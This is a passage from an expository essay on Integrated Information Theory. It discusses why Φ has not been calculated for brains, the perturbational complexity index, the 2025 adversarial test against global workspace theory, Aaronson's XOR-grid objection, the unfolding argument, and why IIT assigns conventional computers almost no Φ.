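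The exclusion rule also applies to scale, so IIT counts only the scale at which integrated information is greatest. In a brain, the units might be single neurons or groups of neurons, and the time step might be short or long. Tononi noted that stimulating one half of the brain would have no effect on the other half within a tenth of a millisecond, so Φ would be zero on that timescale. He expected Φ to peak between tens and hundreds of milliseconds.

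Under this rule, a system can stop being conscious because of a change outside it. If stronger connections to *C* raised the value of *aBC* to 0.20, *aB* would no longer be a complex, even if nothing within it had changed. Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that this contradicts the axiom of intrinsicality, on which an experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that an experience can be independent of any outside observer's point of view and still depend on outside matter. That may remove the contradiction, but the result is still surprising.

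The rule also makes counterexamples to IIT harder to establish. A spinal circuit with feedback loops might have a positive Φ, but under IIT it would not be conscious if it overlapped with a more integrated system. A counterexample has to be an unconscious system with more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it.

### Why nobody has calculated Φ for a brain

An exact calculation has to consider every possible state of a system and every way of cutting it. Both numbers grow very quickly:

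| Units | Possible states | Ways to divide into two parts | Ways to divide into two or more parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 511 | 115,974 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 | about 52 trillion |

These figures leave out the direction of each cut. They also cover only the full set of units, but finding the complexes requires repeating the analysis for its subsets and at every scale. Oizumi and colleagues considered the calculation unfeasible for more than about a dozen units, and faster computers have not raised this limit much. According to Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, a typical example still has only three to six units. She argues that such examples show how different kinds of wiring affect integrated information, and that the results also apply to larger systems. This is convincing for feedforward networks, because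 the argument that they have no Φ doesn't depend on their size. It is less convincing for predictions about how much Φ a particular brain region has.

Integrated information is also hard to calculate from brain data. The calculation requires the probability of every transition between states, but experimenters can't put a brain into every possible state. The method also assumes a finite number of states that are equally likely to begin with. Voltages in the brain vary continuously, and the values of a continuous quantity can't all be treated as equally likely unless the quantity has strict limits.

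Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not even well defined for real physical systems. The formula needs the probability of the next state given only the present one. Suppose a hidden counter makes a lamp flash every third second. If we record only whether the lamp is on, knowing that it is off doesn't tell us whether it is about to flash, because that depends on how long it has been off. Descriptions of brain activity often have this kind of memory. IIT requires comparing all possible scales, so a single scale with memory is enough to block the calculation.

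In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) notes that a finite memory can be removed by including recent states in the description of the present one. Barrett and colleagues discuss a related repair for IIT, which treats every possible past history as equally likely. They say this repair doesn't always produce a stable answer as the histories get longer, so more computing power alone would not solve the problem. They conclude that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system.

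### Substitutes and rival measures

Researchers who study brains therefore use substitutes. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, for which experimenters stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, which is part of the case for integrated information as a correlate of consciousness.

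Barrett and colleagues say that such measures are only proxies for Φ, although some researchers describe them as approximations. An approximation has a known relationship to the true value and a limit on how wrong it can be, while a proxy is informative but has no exact formula behind it, as when national income is used to judge a country's standard of living. They add that the existing proxies reflect at most two of the six axioms. Experiments have linked the perturbational complexity index to an earlier version of Φ in small systems of logic gates, but nobody can make that comparison for a whole brain while Φ remains undefined for whole brains.

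Other researchers have proposed alternative definitions. Tegmark classified them by how they describe the divided system, which probabilities they compare and how they measure the difference. This gives hundreds of possible measures, though only a handful meet his minimum requirements. The definitions also disagree in important cases. For example, IIT 3.0 gives feedforward systems a value of zero, but many alternatives don't.

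One alternative, proposed by Adam Barrett and Anil Seth, is easier to calculate from recordings. It takes the information that the whole system's present state provides about its next state, and subtracts the information that each part provides about its own next state:

$$\varphi = I(\text{whole}) - I(A) - I(B)$$

If all starting states are equally likely, and the outside input to A in the third system is random, the results for the three pairs are the same as in 2004:

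- **Each unit copies the other:** 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits
- **Each unit copies only itself:** 2 − 1 − 1 = 0
- **B copies A:** 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit

But recordings show only the states a system actually enters. Suppose the two self-copying units always start in the same state, either both on or both off. The whole provides only 1 bit about its future, because the second unit adds nothing to the first. Each unit still provides 1 bit about its own future, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The measure has fallen from zero to a negative value, which is hard to interpret, although the wiring hasn't changed and the units still don't affect each other.

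Such disagreements also occur outside contrived examples. Barrett and colleagues describe a comparison of several proxies on simple model systems, where the same change often raised one measure and lowered another. A system can therefore be a counterexample under one definition but not another. For example, an unconscious feedforward system would count against the 2004 version of Φ and Barrett and Seth's measure, but not against IIT 3.0 or 4.0.

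## Why integrated information has been proposed as a correlate of consciousness

Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, so the evidence linking it to consciousness is indirect. The strength of that evidence depends on which of two claims it is meant to support. IIT claims that an experience is identical to a structure of integrated information. A more modest claim, which Mediano and colleagues (2022) called the "weak" version of the theory, is that some measure of integration is higher when people are conscious than when they are not.

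Only the weak version is a claim about a correlate. A measure of integration could track consciousness closely in human brains without being what consciousness is, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature without being temperature. The relationship might not hold in other systems, whereas the identity claim requires it to hold in all of them.

IIT's proponents deny that an experience is a computation, so Φ can be a *computational* correlate only if researchers calculate it for a program's variables instead of for the hardware. A perfect simulation of a brain would then have the same Φ as the brain. But Tononi and Koch (2015) say in *Consciousness* that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing, because its physical parts affect one another so differently from the way neurons do.

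### The cortex and the cerebellum

The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Yet patients who lose part or nearly all of it don't complain that their consciousness has diminished, according to Tononi and Koch, though they walk unsteadily and slur their speech. But widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus can abolish consciousness, and more limited damage to the cortex can remove a single aspect of it, such as colour, even from memories and dreams.

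Tononi attributes the difference to wiring. The areas of the cortex have different functions but interact extensively, whereas patches of the cerebellum work largely independently. He illustrated this with small simulated networks. One network, optimised for Φ, reached 74 bits. Its units all had different connections, and signals could travel from any unit to any other. When he rearranged the connections into small modules, Φ fell considerably. His model of the cerebellum had three modules of eight units with little interaction between them. It formed three separate complexes of 20 bits each instead of one large one.

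These models show that adding neurons can add little integrated information. They don't show that the cerebellum has none, and Tononi expects it to contain many small complexes with low values. On the identity claim, each complex would have a faint experience separate from the person's. On the weak claim, the cerebellum is consistent with a difference of degree, but it would not meet the exclusivity condition unless someone specified how much integrated information consciousness requires.

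Tononi gives a similar explanation for the basal ganglia, which exchange signals with the cortex through many parallel loops. In his simulations, adding such loops generally left the main complex unchanged, because each loop interacted with it only at its two ends. If the brain works this way, the basal ganglia could gate working memory without contributing directly to experience. He also suggests that practice transfers parts of a task to isolated circuits, which would explain why experienced drivers no longer notice every movement of the pedals, as they did when learning.

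### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Tononi interprets studies of these patients as showing that each half has its own private experience after the surgery. His theory predicts this. When he cut the connections between the two halves of a simulated network, its main complex split into two smaller ones. A much weaker complex still included both halves because they shared an input from below the cortex. He notes that emotional arousal seems to reach both halves in patients.

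It is harder to establish that a patient has two streams of experience. Usually only one half of the brain can speak, so researchers have to judge the other by its behaviour. This behaviour shows that information available to one half is unavailable to the other, which is a split in access consciousness. Researchers can only infer whether phenomenal consciousness splits too. Other theories could also explain the split in access, since cutting the fibres would interfere with any process that shares information across the brain.

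### Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia

Sleep is useful evidence because the same brain, with the same wiring, can be conscious or not. In deep sleep, neurons in the cortex fire about as often on average as they do in quiet wakefulness, so reduced activity does not explain the loss of consciousness. During a generalised seizure, neurons fire at their maximum rate, all together, yet the person loses consciousness.

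In deep sleep, the pattern of neural activity changes, with neurons across the cortex switching between an active phase and a silent one about once a second. In a computer model of the visual system, Tononi found that different disturbances had different effects in the waking mode. In the sleeping mode, the whole network switched into the active or the silent phase regardless of the disturbance. Φ would therefore fall even though the connections were intact, because the network's response no longer carried much information about what had caused it. Tononi says that neurons become similarly unready to respond in deep anaesthesia.

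This explanation implies that directly disturbing the cortex should produce a varied response in someone who is conscious and a local or uniform one in someone who isn't. Researchers can measure this response, unlike the value of Φ.

### The perturbational complexity index

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index for this purpose. They calculated it in five steps:

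1. A magnetic coil next to the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex. The researchers repeat the pulse, 150 times in their published example, and average the responses.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the first 300 milliseconds of the response, and a computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced it.
3. A statistical test determines whether each part responded significantly at each moment. This produces a grid of 1s and 0s, with a row for each part and a column for each moment.
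4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, measures how much of the grid is not just repetition.
5. The researchers divide the result by the grid's entropy, which depends on its proportion of 1s, so that they can compare grids with different amounts of activity.

The algorithm in step 4 breaks a sequence into pieces, starting a new piece whenever it can no longer copy what came before. It breaks the regular sequence 0101010101010101 into three pieces, and 0110100010111001, which is just as long, into seven.

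A response can score low because the pulse affects only a small area, which leaves most of the grid empty, or because it affects a large area whose parts all respond alike, which makes the rows repeat one another. Casali and colleagues saw both in one sleeping volunteer. A pulse set off a complex chain of responses while the volunteer was awake, but only a short, local response during deep sleep. A stronger pulse during sleep produced a slow wave across much of the cortex. The index was 0.51 in wakefulness but only 0.21 and 0.23 in the two sleep sessions, so it stayed low even when the response was widespread.

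### How well the index separates people

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions with 52 people, including 20 patients with brain injuries:

| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
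| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

Among healthy people, any cut-off between 0.31 and 0.44 would have separated all the waking measurements from those in deep sleep, deep sedation and anaesthesia. The two locked-in patients could communicate only by moving their eyes, so their high scores suggest that the index doesn't simply measure how much a person can do.

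*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* reports that researchers generally take a value below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness. This cut-off is at the top of the range that Casali and colleagues found in unconscious people, so a doctor using it is more likely to mistake an unconscious patient for a conscious one than the reverse, which is probably the safer mistake. But a cut-off nearly always performs well on the data used to choose it, and here the margin for patients is thin. The lowest score in the minimally conscious group was 0.32, while the scores of healthy, awake people had a standard deviation of 0.05.

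The vegetative patients also show why the index is hard to check. Doctors diagnose a vegetative state when a patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness, so a high score could mean either that the index is wrong or that the patient is conscious but unable to show it. This conflict did not arise in the study, which had only six vegetative patients, all with low scores.

Dreams provide a better test because the sleeper can describe them afterwards. One volunteer scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep, within the waking range, and reported a dream on waking. This is only one case, but *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of two decades of research, found that many measures of complexity were higher when people were conscious, including while dreaming and under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but still having experiences. However, some of the studies compared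 only group averages, and a difference between averages may not be enough to classify an individual.

Later research has linked low complexity in patients to the mechanism that Tononi proposed for sleep. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) studied patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the newer name for the vegetative state. They found that the cortex of these patients falls silent for periods, as it does in sleep, and that this disrupts its complex responses even though the patients are awake.

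The equipment is hard to use in a hospital, so other researchers are looking for measures that need no magnetic pulse. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* reports that some measures of spontaneous brain activity can also distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia. In the paper's computer model, the conditions that produced complex responses to a disturbance also produced complex spontaneous activity.

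### Why the index does not measure Φ

The index and Φ both reflect the idea that consciousness needs unity and variety. But calculating the index doesn't involve dividing the system into parts, and it uses the responses to a few pulses rather than every possible state.

The index and Φ could disagree completely. If a pulse entered a large network whose signals flow only one way, along branches with different delays, the response could be widespread, varied and hard to compress. The index would then be high, but Φ would be zero under the later versions of IIT. A higher index also doesn't always mean more integration. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* points out that a completely random response would score 1, while ordinary wakefulness falls in the middle of the scale.

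The index's success therefore supports the weak claim much more than the identity claim. It doesn't favour IIT over its main rival, global workspace theory, which also links consciousness to complex brain activity, as *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* notes. And since the index gives one number for a whole brain state, it can't explain why someone sees a face and not a house.

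### The adversarial test of 2025

To test the two theories against each other, their proponents agreed on an experiment with neutral researchers and made conflicting predictions in advance. The neutral teams collected and analysed the data, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

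The experiment had 256 participants. Brain scans (fMRI) were used for 120 of them and magnetic recordings from outside the head (MEG) for 102, while the other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All of them viewed clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each round they had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object. With those targets, letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, and in other rounds faces and objects were irrelevant. This let the researchers separate seeing a picture from using it for the task.

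| | IIT predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | Mainly the back of the cortex, with the front adding nothing | The front as well | The back represented category and orientation; the front represented category but little or no orientation |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | Brief bursts at the front when the picture appears and disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; no burst at the front when the picture disappeared |
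| Which areas synchronise | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The back and front, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither |

IIT passed the second test by the agreed criteria, but not impressively. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex showed activity that tracked how long a picture was visible. Information about a face's orientation also faded there after half a second, though the face remained in view. Proponents of IIT suggest that it faded because tiny eye movements had shifted the image to different neurons.

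The third test produced the most direct challenge to IIT. Someone looking at a face sees both that it is a face and its particular contours in a particular place. Early visual areas represent the contours, and later ones represent the category. If both belong to one experience, IIT implies that the neurons in these areas must affect one another for as long as the experience lasts. The theory's proponents expected this to produce lasting synchrony in fast rhythms known as gamma waves.

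The electrodes inside the skull did detect synchrony, but it was slower than gamma and lasted less than 0.75 seconds. Most of it arose because both areas responded to the appearance of the same picture. An exploratory analysis, which looked for areas whose signals strengthened and weakened together, found a brief link in the gamma range between early visual areas and areas that respond to objects. It also found brief links between the back and front of the cortex, as workspace theory had predicted.

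In their response, the proponents of IIT accepted that the prediction had failed but blamed the measurements. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and each exploratory comparison involving those early areas used just four patients. They also objected that the researchers had included electrodes that responded only briefly, although the original plan required activity throughout, and suggested that the synchrony might occur in rhythms slower than gamma.

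The shortage of electrodes is a fair excuse. In the planned analysis of these recordings, the evidence against lasting synchrony ranged from almost none to moderate, with Bayes factors between 1.15 and 4.9 (a value of 1 favours neither side). The magnetic recordings gave somewhat firmer evidence against it. The objection about the choice of electrodes is weaker, since Ferrante and colleagues got similar results when they used only electrodes that the pictures had activated, though this analysis was less strict than the original plan. The appeal to slower rhythms is the weakest defence, because the synchrony in those rhythms was also short-lived and the prediction was that it would last.

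Workspace theory had problems at least as serious. It predicted bursts of activity in the prefrontal cortex both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, but none of the 655 electrodes there showed both. Poor equipment can't easily explain this, because prefrontal electrodes picked up strong responses when pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas picked up responses when pictures disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner.

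The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when certain brain activity occurs, not their mathematics. Neurons can affect one another without firing in synchrony, so a lack of synchrony does not show a lack of integrated information. Because the participants saw every picture clearly, the results bear on whether the predicted activity is necessary for consciousness. Even if all of IIT's predictions had been confirmed, the experiment would not have shown that such activity is absent from unconscious processing.

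*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's main lesson is about measurement, not the theories. This is persuasive for the synchrony result, but less so for the missing bursts in the prefrontal cortex. Animal experiments may help, since researchers can record from single neurons and place electrodes more densely in the early visual areas. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

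## Integrated information in simple physical systems and unconscious perception

If integrated information is a correlate of consciousness, unconscious systems should have little or none of it. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described very simple systems that could have more integrated information than a human brain.

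His first example is a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. In a small version, three units hold the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 6, and the arithmetic wraps round at 7 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. At the next step the units hold

$$a + b + c, \qquad a + 2b + 4c, \qquad a + 3b + 2c$$

Changing any one of the original numbers changes all three results. In the 2004 method for calculating Φ, random noise in one unit therefore produces log<sub>2</sub>(7), or about 2.8 bits, of effective information in the other two, and noise in those two produces 2.8 bits in the first. The total is the same whichever unit we separate from the other two, so Φ is 5.6 bits. The three units together can hold only 8.4 bits.

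The rule evaluates a polynomial with coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* at three points. Reed–Solomon codes do the same with longer lists of coefficients. CD and DVD players use these codes to correct errors, which works because each number affects the whole result. Aaronson remarks that nobody thinks switching on a DVD player creates a mind.

He then calculated Φ for a version with *n* units, each of which can take *p* values:

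$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2} \log_2 p$$

This is half the information the system can hold, and it has no upper limit. With about 10<sup>14</sup> units, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a brain.

Aaronson had to make the system less integrated to get this result. In his original version, every cut tied for weakest after adjusting for the size of the parts, but different cuts gave different totals, so Φ had no definite value. He broke the tie by making pairs of units compute the same thing. He took this as a sign that the definition of Φ was fragile, though his main objection doesn't depend on it.

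One could object that a real machine would need many small components to carry out the rule, and that Φ might be low if calculated for those components. Aaronson answered with a network of XOR gates, which switch on when an odd number of their inputs are on. If the wires form an expander graph, every group of gates up to a certain size connects to a larger group, even if each gate has only three wires. Dividing the network into two large parts then means cutting many wires, so Φ can grow roughly in proportion to the number of gates.

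The later versions of IIT give one-way systems a Φ of zero, and Aaronson's examples turn an input into an output and stop. But he pointed out that feeding the output back in as the next input creates the missing loop.

He allowed that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness, and that looking for integration might be a decent way to find the relevant parts of a brain. But the exclusivity condition requires a high Φ to be sufficient for consciousness, and he denied that it is.

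### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi replied within days. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi noted that the calculations didn't use the latest version of the theory, but accepted the main point that a large enough network of XOR gates would be conscious. In his view, even a flat square grid in which each gate connects only to its neighbours would be enough, without the elaborate wiring of an expander.

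The 2004 measure shows why the shape of the network matters. If we cut a line of gates in the middle, one gate on each side loses a neighbour, so 1 bit crosses in each direction however long the line is. If we cut a square grid down the middle, every gate along the cut loses a neighbour. A grid of *n* gates has √*n* gates on each side, so its Φ is about 2√*n* bits:

| Gates | Φ in a line | Φ in a square grid |
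|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 bits | about 20 bits |
| 10,000 | 2 bits | about 200 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 2 bits | about 2,000 bits |

The network that Tononi optimised for high Φ in 2004 reached 74 bits. A grid with 37 gates on each side would roughly match it.

Tononi defended the conscious grid partly by arguing that science often overturns common sense, as it did when astronomers showed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Aaronson answered with an analogy to temperature. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, the reading would not be a discovery about heat, because "hot" partly means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks we likewise grasp what "conscious" means through clear cases, such as people, who are conscious, and walls, which are not, so a definition that gets those cases wrong must be about something else.

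The analogy is good, but it assumes that a grid is as clearly unconscious as ice is cold. We can feel that ice is cold by touching it, whereas our confidence about the grid comes from how little it resembles anything we know to be conscious. That is a reason for doubt, though a weaker one than Aaronson suggests.

Aaronson's point about the cerebellum is harder to answer. Tononi counts it as a success for IIT that the cerebellum seems to have little integrated information, because everyone agrees that it contributes little to consciousness. But the cerebellum could have a separate experience that the person knows nothing about, just as the grid could have an experience unknown to us. Aaronson argues that if common opinion about the cerebellum is good enough evidence for IIT, common opinion about the grid should be good enough evidence against it.

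Tononi also appealed to the experience of looking at a blank wall, which seems empty but includes countless locations, each above, below, near or far from others. He proposed that a grid has the same structure. Barrett and colleagues explain how later work made this more precise. A connected patch of a grid can't be split without cutting wires, so it contributes to the grid's structure as a unit, whereas two separate patches do not. Connected patches overlap in the same way as regions of the visual field.

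This could help explain why visual space feels extended, since parts of the visual cortex are wired like grids. But the explanation starts with a brain we already know is conscious, so it doesn't show that a grid on its own has any experience. Aaronson similarly points out that looking at a rope gives him an experience of ordered locations, but a line of XOR gates has a tiny Φ, and Tononi doesn't conclude that it is conscious.

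Barrett and colleagues offer a milder defence. They accept that a large grid of inactive gates has a very high Φ but deny that it has a great deal of consciousness. Its experience would be an unchanging empty space, without objects, thoughts or a sense of time. They suggest describing consciousness along several dimensions, of which Φ is only one. They even say that the grid would have an experience when first assembled but none afterwards, as long as it stayed inactive.

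It is hard to see why the experience should end, since IIT calculates Φ from the grid's present state, and Φ stays the same. Some grids would also be active, since switching on one gate in a grid of XOR gates produces a complicated pattern that spreads outwards. The claim that the experience would be spatially empty is more plausible and makes the conclusion less absurd, but the grid would still be conscious.

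Tononi's reply technically preserves the exclusivity condition, because if the grid is conscious, it isn't a case of integrated information without consciousness. But the same reply would work for any physical system with a high Φ, so no such system could count against the theory. Exclusivity would then hold because we use the theory to decide which systems are conscious, and we would have no independent evidence for it. Anyone who relies on ordinary judgements about consciousness, as most researchers looking for correlates do, should conclude that a high Φ is not sufficient for consciousness.

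### Automata and cells

The line and grid of XOR gates are examples of cellular automata, in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. In *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) calculated IIT 3.0's version of Φ for small one-dimensional automata and found that those with a high Φ were likely to behave in complex ways. This link to complexity gives the theory some support, but hardly anyone would regard a short row of cells following a fixed rule as conscious, however complex its behaviour.

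Living cells contain suitable feedback loops too. In 2000, biologists built a switch in the bacterium *E. coli* from two genes that repress each other. If each gene is either on or off and at every step takes the opposite of the other's previous state, the switch is equivalent to the pair of units that copy each other, with the labels "on" and "off" swapped for one gene. Its Φ is therefore 2 bits by the 2004 measure and 1 in IIT 3.0, which was enough for Oizumi and colleagues to regard such a pair as minimally conscious.

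*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall et al., 2017) gives a more realistic example, applying IIT 3.0 to a published model of the cell cycle in fission yeast. The model represents the molecules that control when the cell divides as units that are on or off. Marshall and colleagues identified groups of units that form integrated wholes. They presented the result as a way to study a cell's autonomy and perhaps to distinguish life from non-life, not as evidence that yeast has experiences.

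Ruan and Li (2024) give that interpretation some support in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*. They argue that the more basic level of IIT describes autonomous systems, or systems that have reached some other critical level of complexity, and that it is a further claim that the theory describes consciousness. If they are right, we would expect cells to have integrated information whether or not they feel anything.

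None of these figures is the Φ of an actual cell, because the models treat genes and molecules as indivisible units. According to Barrett and colleagues, the theory still implies that matter everywhere belongs to some conscious system, usually one with almost no experience. They suggest calling these minimal cases "proto-consciousness" and reserving "consciousness" for systems whose structure is comparable in complexity to a waking human moment.

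A threshold value of Φ would exclude the yeast and the bacterial switch but not all grids, since a large enough grid would exceed any such value. To exclude grids as well, the threshold would have to be based on the complexity of the structure that Φ summarises, and nobody has said exactly how to measure that complexity or where to set the threshold.

### Combining information without awareness

Integration in the loose sense of combining pieces of information clearly occurs without consciousness, as when a cat's spinal cord corrects a stumble. A more interesting question is whether people can combine complicated information, such as the parts of a scene, without being aware of it. If they can't, this loose kind of integration might still be a correlate in Cleeremans's weaker sense, in that conscious processing has more of it.

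In 2011, Mudrik and colleagues measured how long hidden scenes took to become visible. They used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye can hide a picture shown to the other for several seconds. Scenes with an object that didn't belong, such as a chessboard that a cook is putting in the oven, became visible sooner than ordinary ones. This suggested that people had related the object to its setting before they saw either.

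In a second experiment, published in 2013, Mudrik and Koch showed people a masked scene and then a visible one. People responded more slowly to the visible scene if the masked one had contained an incongruous object.

The review *Information integration without awareness* (Mudrik, Faivre and Koch, 2014) concludes that some integration is possible without consciousness, but that it covers shorter distances and times, involves simpler associations, or relies on associations that the person first learned consciously. An experiment by Faivre and colleagues illustrates the last point. They presented a written digit too briefly to see and a spoken digit too quietly to hear. Whether the two digits matched affected how quickly people then compared a visible letter with an audible one, but only if they had already practised the task with digits they could perceive.

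The two findings about scenes have not held up well. Moors and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments with continuous flash suppression and found no convincing evidence that incongruous scenes became visible sooner. They thought simple visual differences between the two sets of pictures might have produced the original effect. Biderman and Mudrik (2018) tried and failed to reproduce the masked-scene experiment, and their statistical analysis favoured there being no effect. They wrote that there was no compelling evidence that people detect incongruous scenes unconsciously. Mudrik had helped to produce both of the original findings, which makes her later verdict more credible.

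Surprisingly, when people in their experiment could see a briefly presented scene, an incongruous object slowed them down even if they noticed nothing odd about it. So people may relate an object to its setting without being aware of the relation, as long as they are aware of the scene.

Research on unconscious language processing has had similar problems. Sklar and colleagues (2012) reported that hidden phrases became visible sooner if their meaning was unusual, an effect that would require people to combine the meanings of several words unconsciously. Rabagliati and colleagues (2018) ran ten larger studies and found no evidence that people understood hidden words or phrases at all.

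These failures weaken a popular argument against integration as a correlate. In 2015, Tononi and Koch themselves listed judging whether a scene is congruous among the things people seem to do without consciousness, and that example no longer has good support. But a failure to find unconscious integration under one kind of mask doesn't show that it never happens, because strong masks may suppress the picture so thoroughly that little is left to integrate.

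Even if the experiments with masked pictures had succeeded, they would not have refuted IIT. They don't measure Φ, and signals can combine in a one-way sweep through the visual system without producing any.

### The unfolding argument

Since a feedforward system has zero Φ, IIT implies that it could behave exactly like a conscious system without experiencing anything. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig et al., 2019) argues that this makes the theory either false or untestable.

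Take a lamp with one button that turns it on and off. A single recurrent unit can control it by combining its own previous state with the latest press:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \text{ XOR } x_t$$

Here *x* is 1 if someone presses the button at that step and 0 if not. A feedforward network can do the same job by storing recent inputs in a chain of extra units. If the lamp starts off, its state after three steps is

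$$s_3 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2 \text{ XOR } x_3$$

For the first four steps, someone who saw only the button and the lamp could not tell which circuit was inside. The difference would show after that, when the feedforward network runs out of stored inputs, but a longer chain would postpone this for as long as an experiment lasted. "Unfolding" means replacing loops with a feedforward chain like this one.

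Doerig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a brain:

1. Scientists find out what people experience from what they say and do.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that would say and do the same things.
3. IIT holds that the first can be conscious and the second cannot.
4. No experiment that relies on what the two networks say and do could show that this is right.

If we believe the feedforward twin when it reports seeing a face, we must reject IIT. If we don't believe it, we seem to have no reason to trust the same report from the original system, and IIT depends on such reports for its evidence. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) extended the argument to other substitutions that change a system's mechanisms without changing its responses.

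Albantakis replies that the argument leaves out first-person experience. A healthy adult who reports seeing a face can confirm the report from their own experience. If the feedforward twin is unconscious, it has no experience that could confirm its report. We would then have good reason to trust human reports but no reason to trust the twin's.

This reply explains how evidence from people could support IIT, but it provides no evidence about the twin, so the theory's supporters have to extrapolate. Albantakis argues that we should judge theories by how well they explain human consciousness and then accept what the best one implies about other systems. Scientists reason this way about places they can't visit, such as the centre of the Sun. In those cases, however, rival theories usually make different predictions about something we can measure, whereas a feedforward twin would give the same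 answers whichever theory of consciousness was correct.

The twin is also very impractical. A feedforward copy of a brain would need new units for every moment of its past that might still affect its behaviour. Anyone is therefore unlikely ever to have to decide whether to believe such a copy, but the problem remains in principle.

The unfolding argument may also prove too much. Albantakis points out that it threatens other theories that tie consciousness to how a system works inside, such as recurrent processing theory. If only inputs and outputs mattered, a giant table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs would be as conscious as a person, which few people believe. Most proposed correlates, including top-down gating, concern what happens between input and output, so accepting the argument in full would cast doubt on nearly all of them.

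Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, pressed a related objection with systems that match in their internal sequence of states as well as their behaviour. Two simple counters illustrate the idea. Each has two units and counts repeatedly from 0 to 3:

| Count | First counter | Second counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
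| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |

In the first counter, the right-hand unit flips at every step, regardless of the left-hand unit's state. Influence runs only from right to left, so the pair has zero Φ in the later versions of IIT. In the second, the left-hand unit copies the right-hand one, and the right-hand unit takes the opposite of the left-hand one's state. Because the units influence each other, the pair has a positive Φ. Yet both counters have the same number of units and go through the same cycle of four states, with different labels for 2 and 3.

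In a physical counter, the digits are the states of actual components, so the choice of code affects how those components interact. Holding the left-hand component still would disrupt the right-hand one in the second counter but have no effect on it in the first. So although it seems odd that consciousness should depend on a choice of code, IIT distinguishes the counters by a real difference between them. We still need an independent reason to think that this difference matters to experience.

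### Why conventional computers get almost no Φ

The same emphasis on physical causes explains IIT's position on computers. Albantakis describes a study by Findlay and colleagues (2024), who designed a toy computer out of simple logic units and programmed it to simulate a small integrated network. The computer reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, but its cause-effect structure was completely different. Findlay and colleagues argue that the result doesn't depend on which network the computer simulates, so a different program would not make the computer conscious in the way that the simulated system is. They extend the conclusion to full-sized computers that simulate brains.

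Together with Tononi's reply to Aaronson, this implies that a large sheet of XOR gates would be conscious, while a computer that held intelligent conversations by simulating every neuron in a human brain would experience next to nothing. These conclusions are consistent, since both follow from how the hardware is wired, but they depart sharply from our usual reasons for attributing consciousness, which are based on what something can do.

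A *computational* correlate requires calculating Φ for a program's variables, which would avoid the verdict about computers. But a simulated grid would then score as highly as a physical one, and a few lines of code can simulate a million XOR gates on an ordinary laptop. Tononi can say that his conscious grid is a special physical object, but in the computational version anyone could create a conscious grid in seconds and then delete it, which makes Aaronson's objection stronger.

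### The dispute over whether IIT is science

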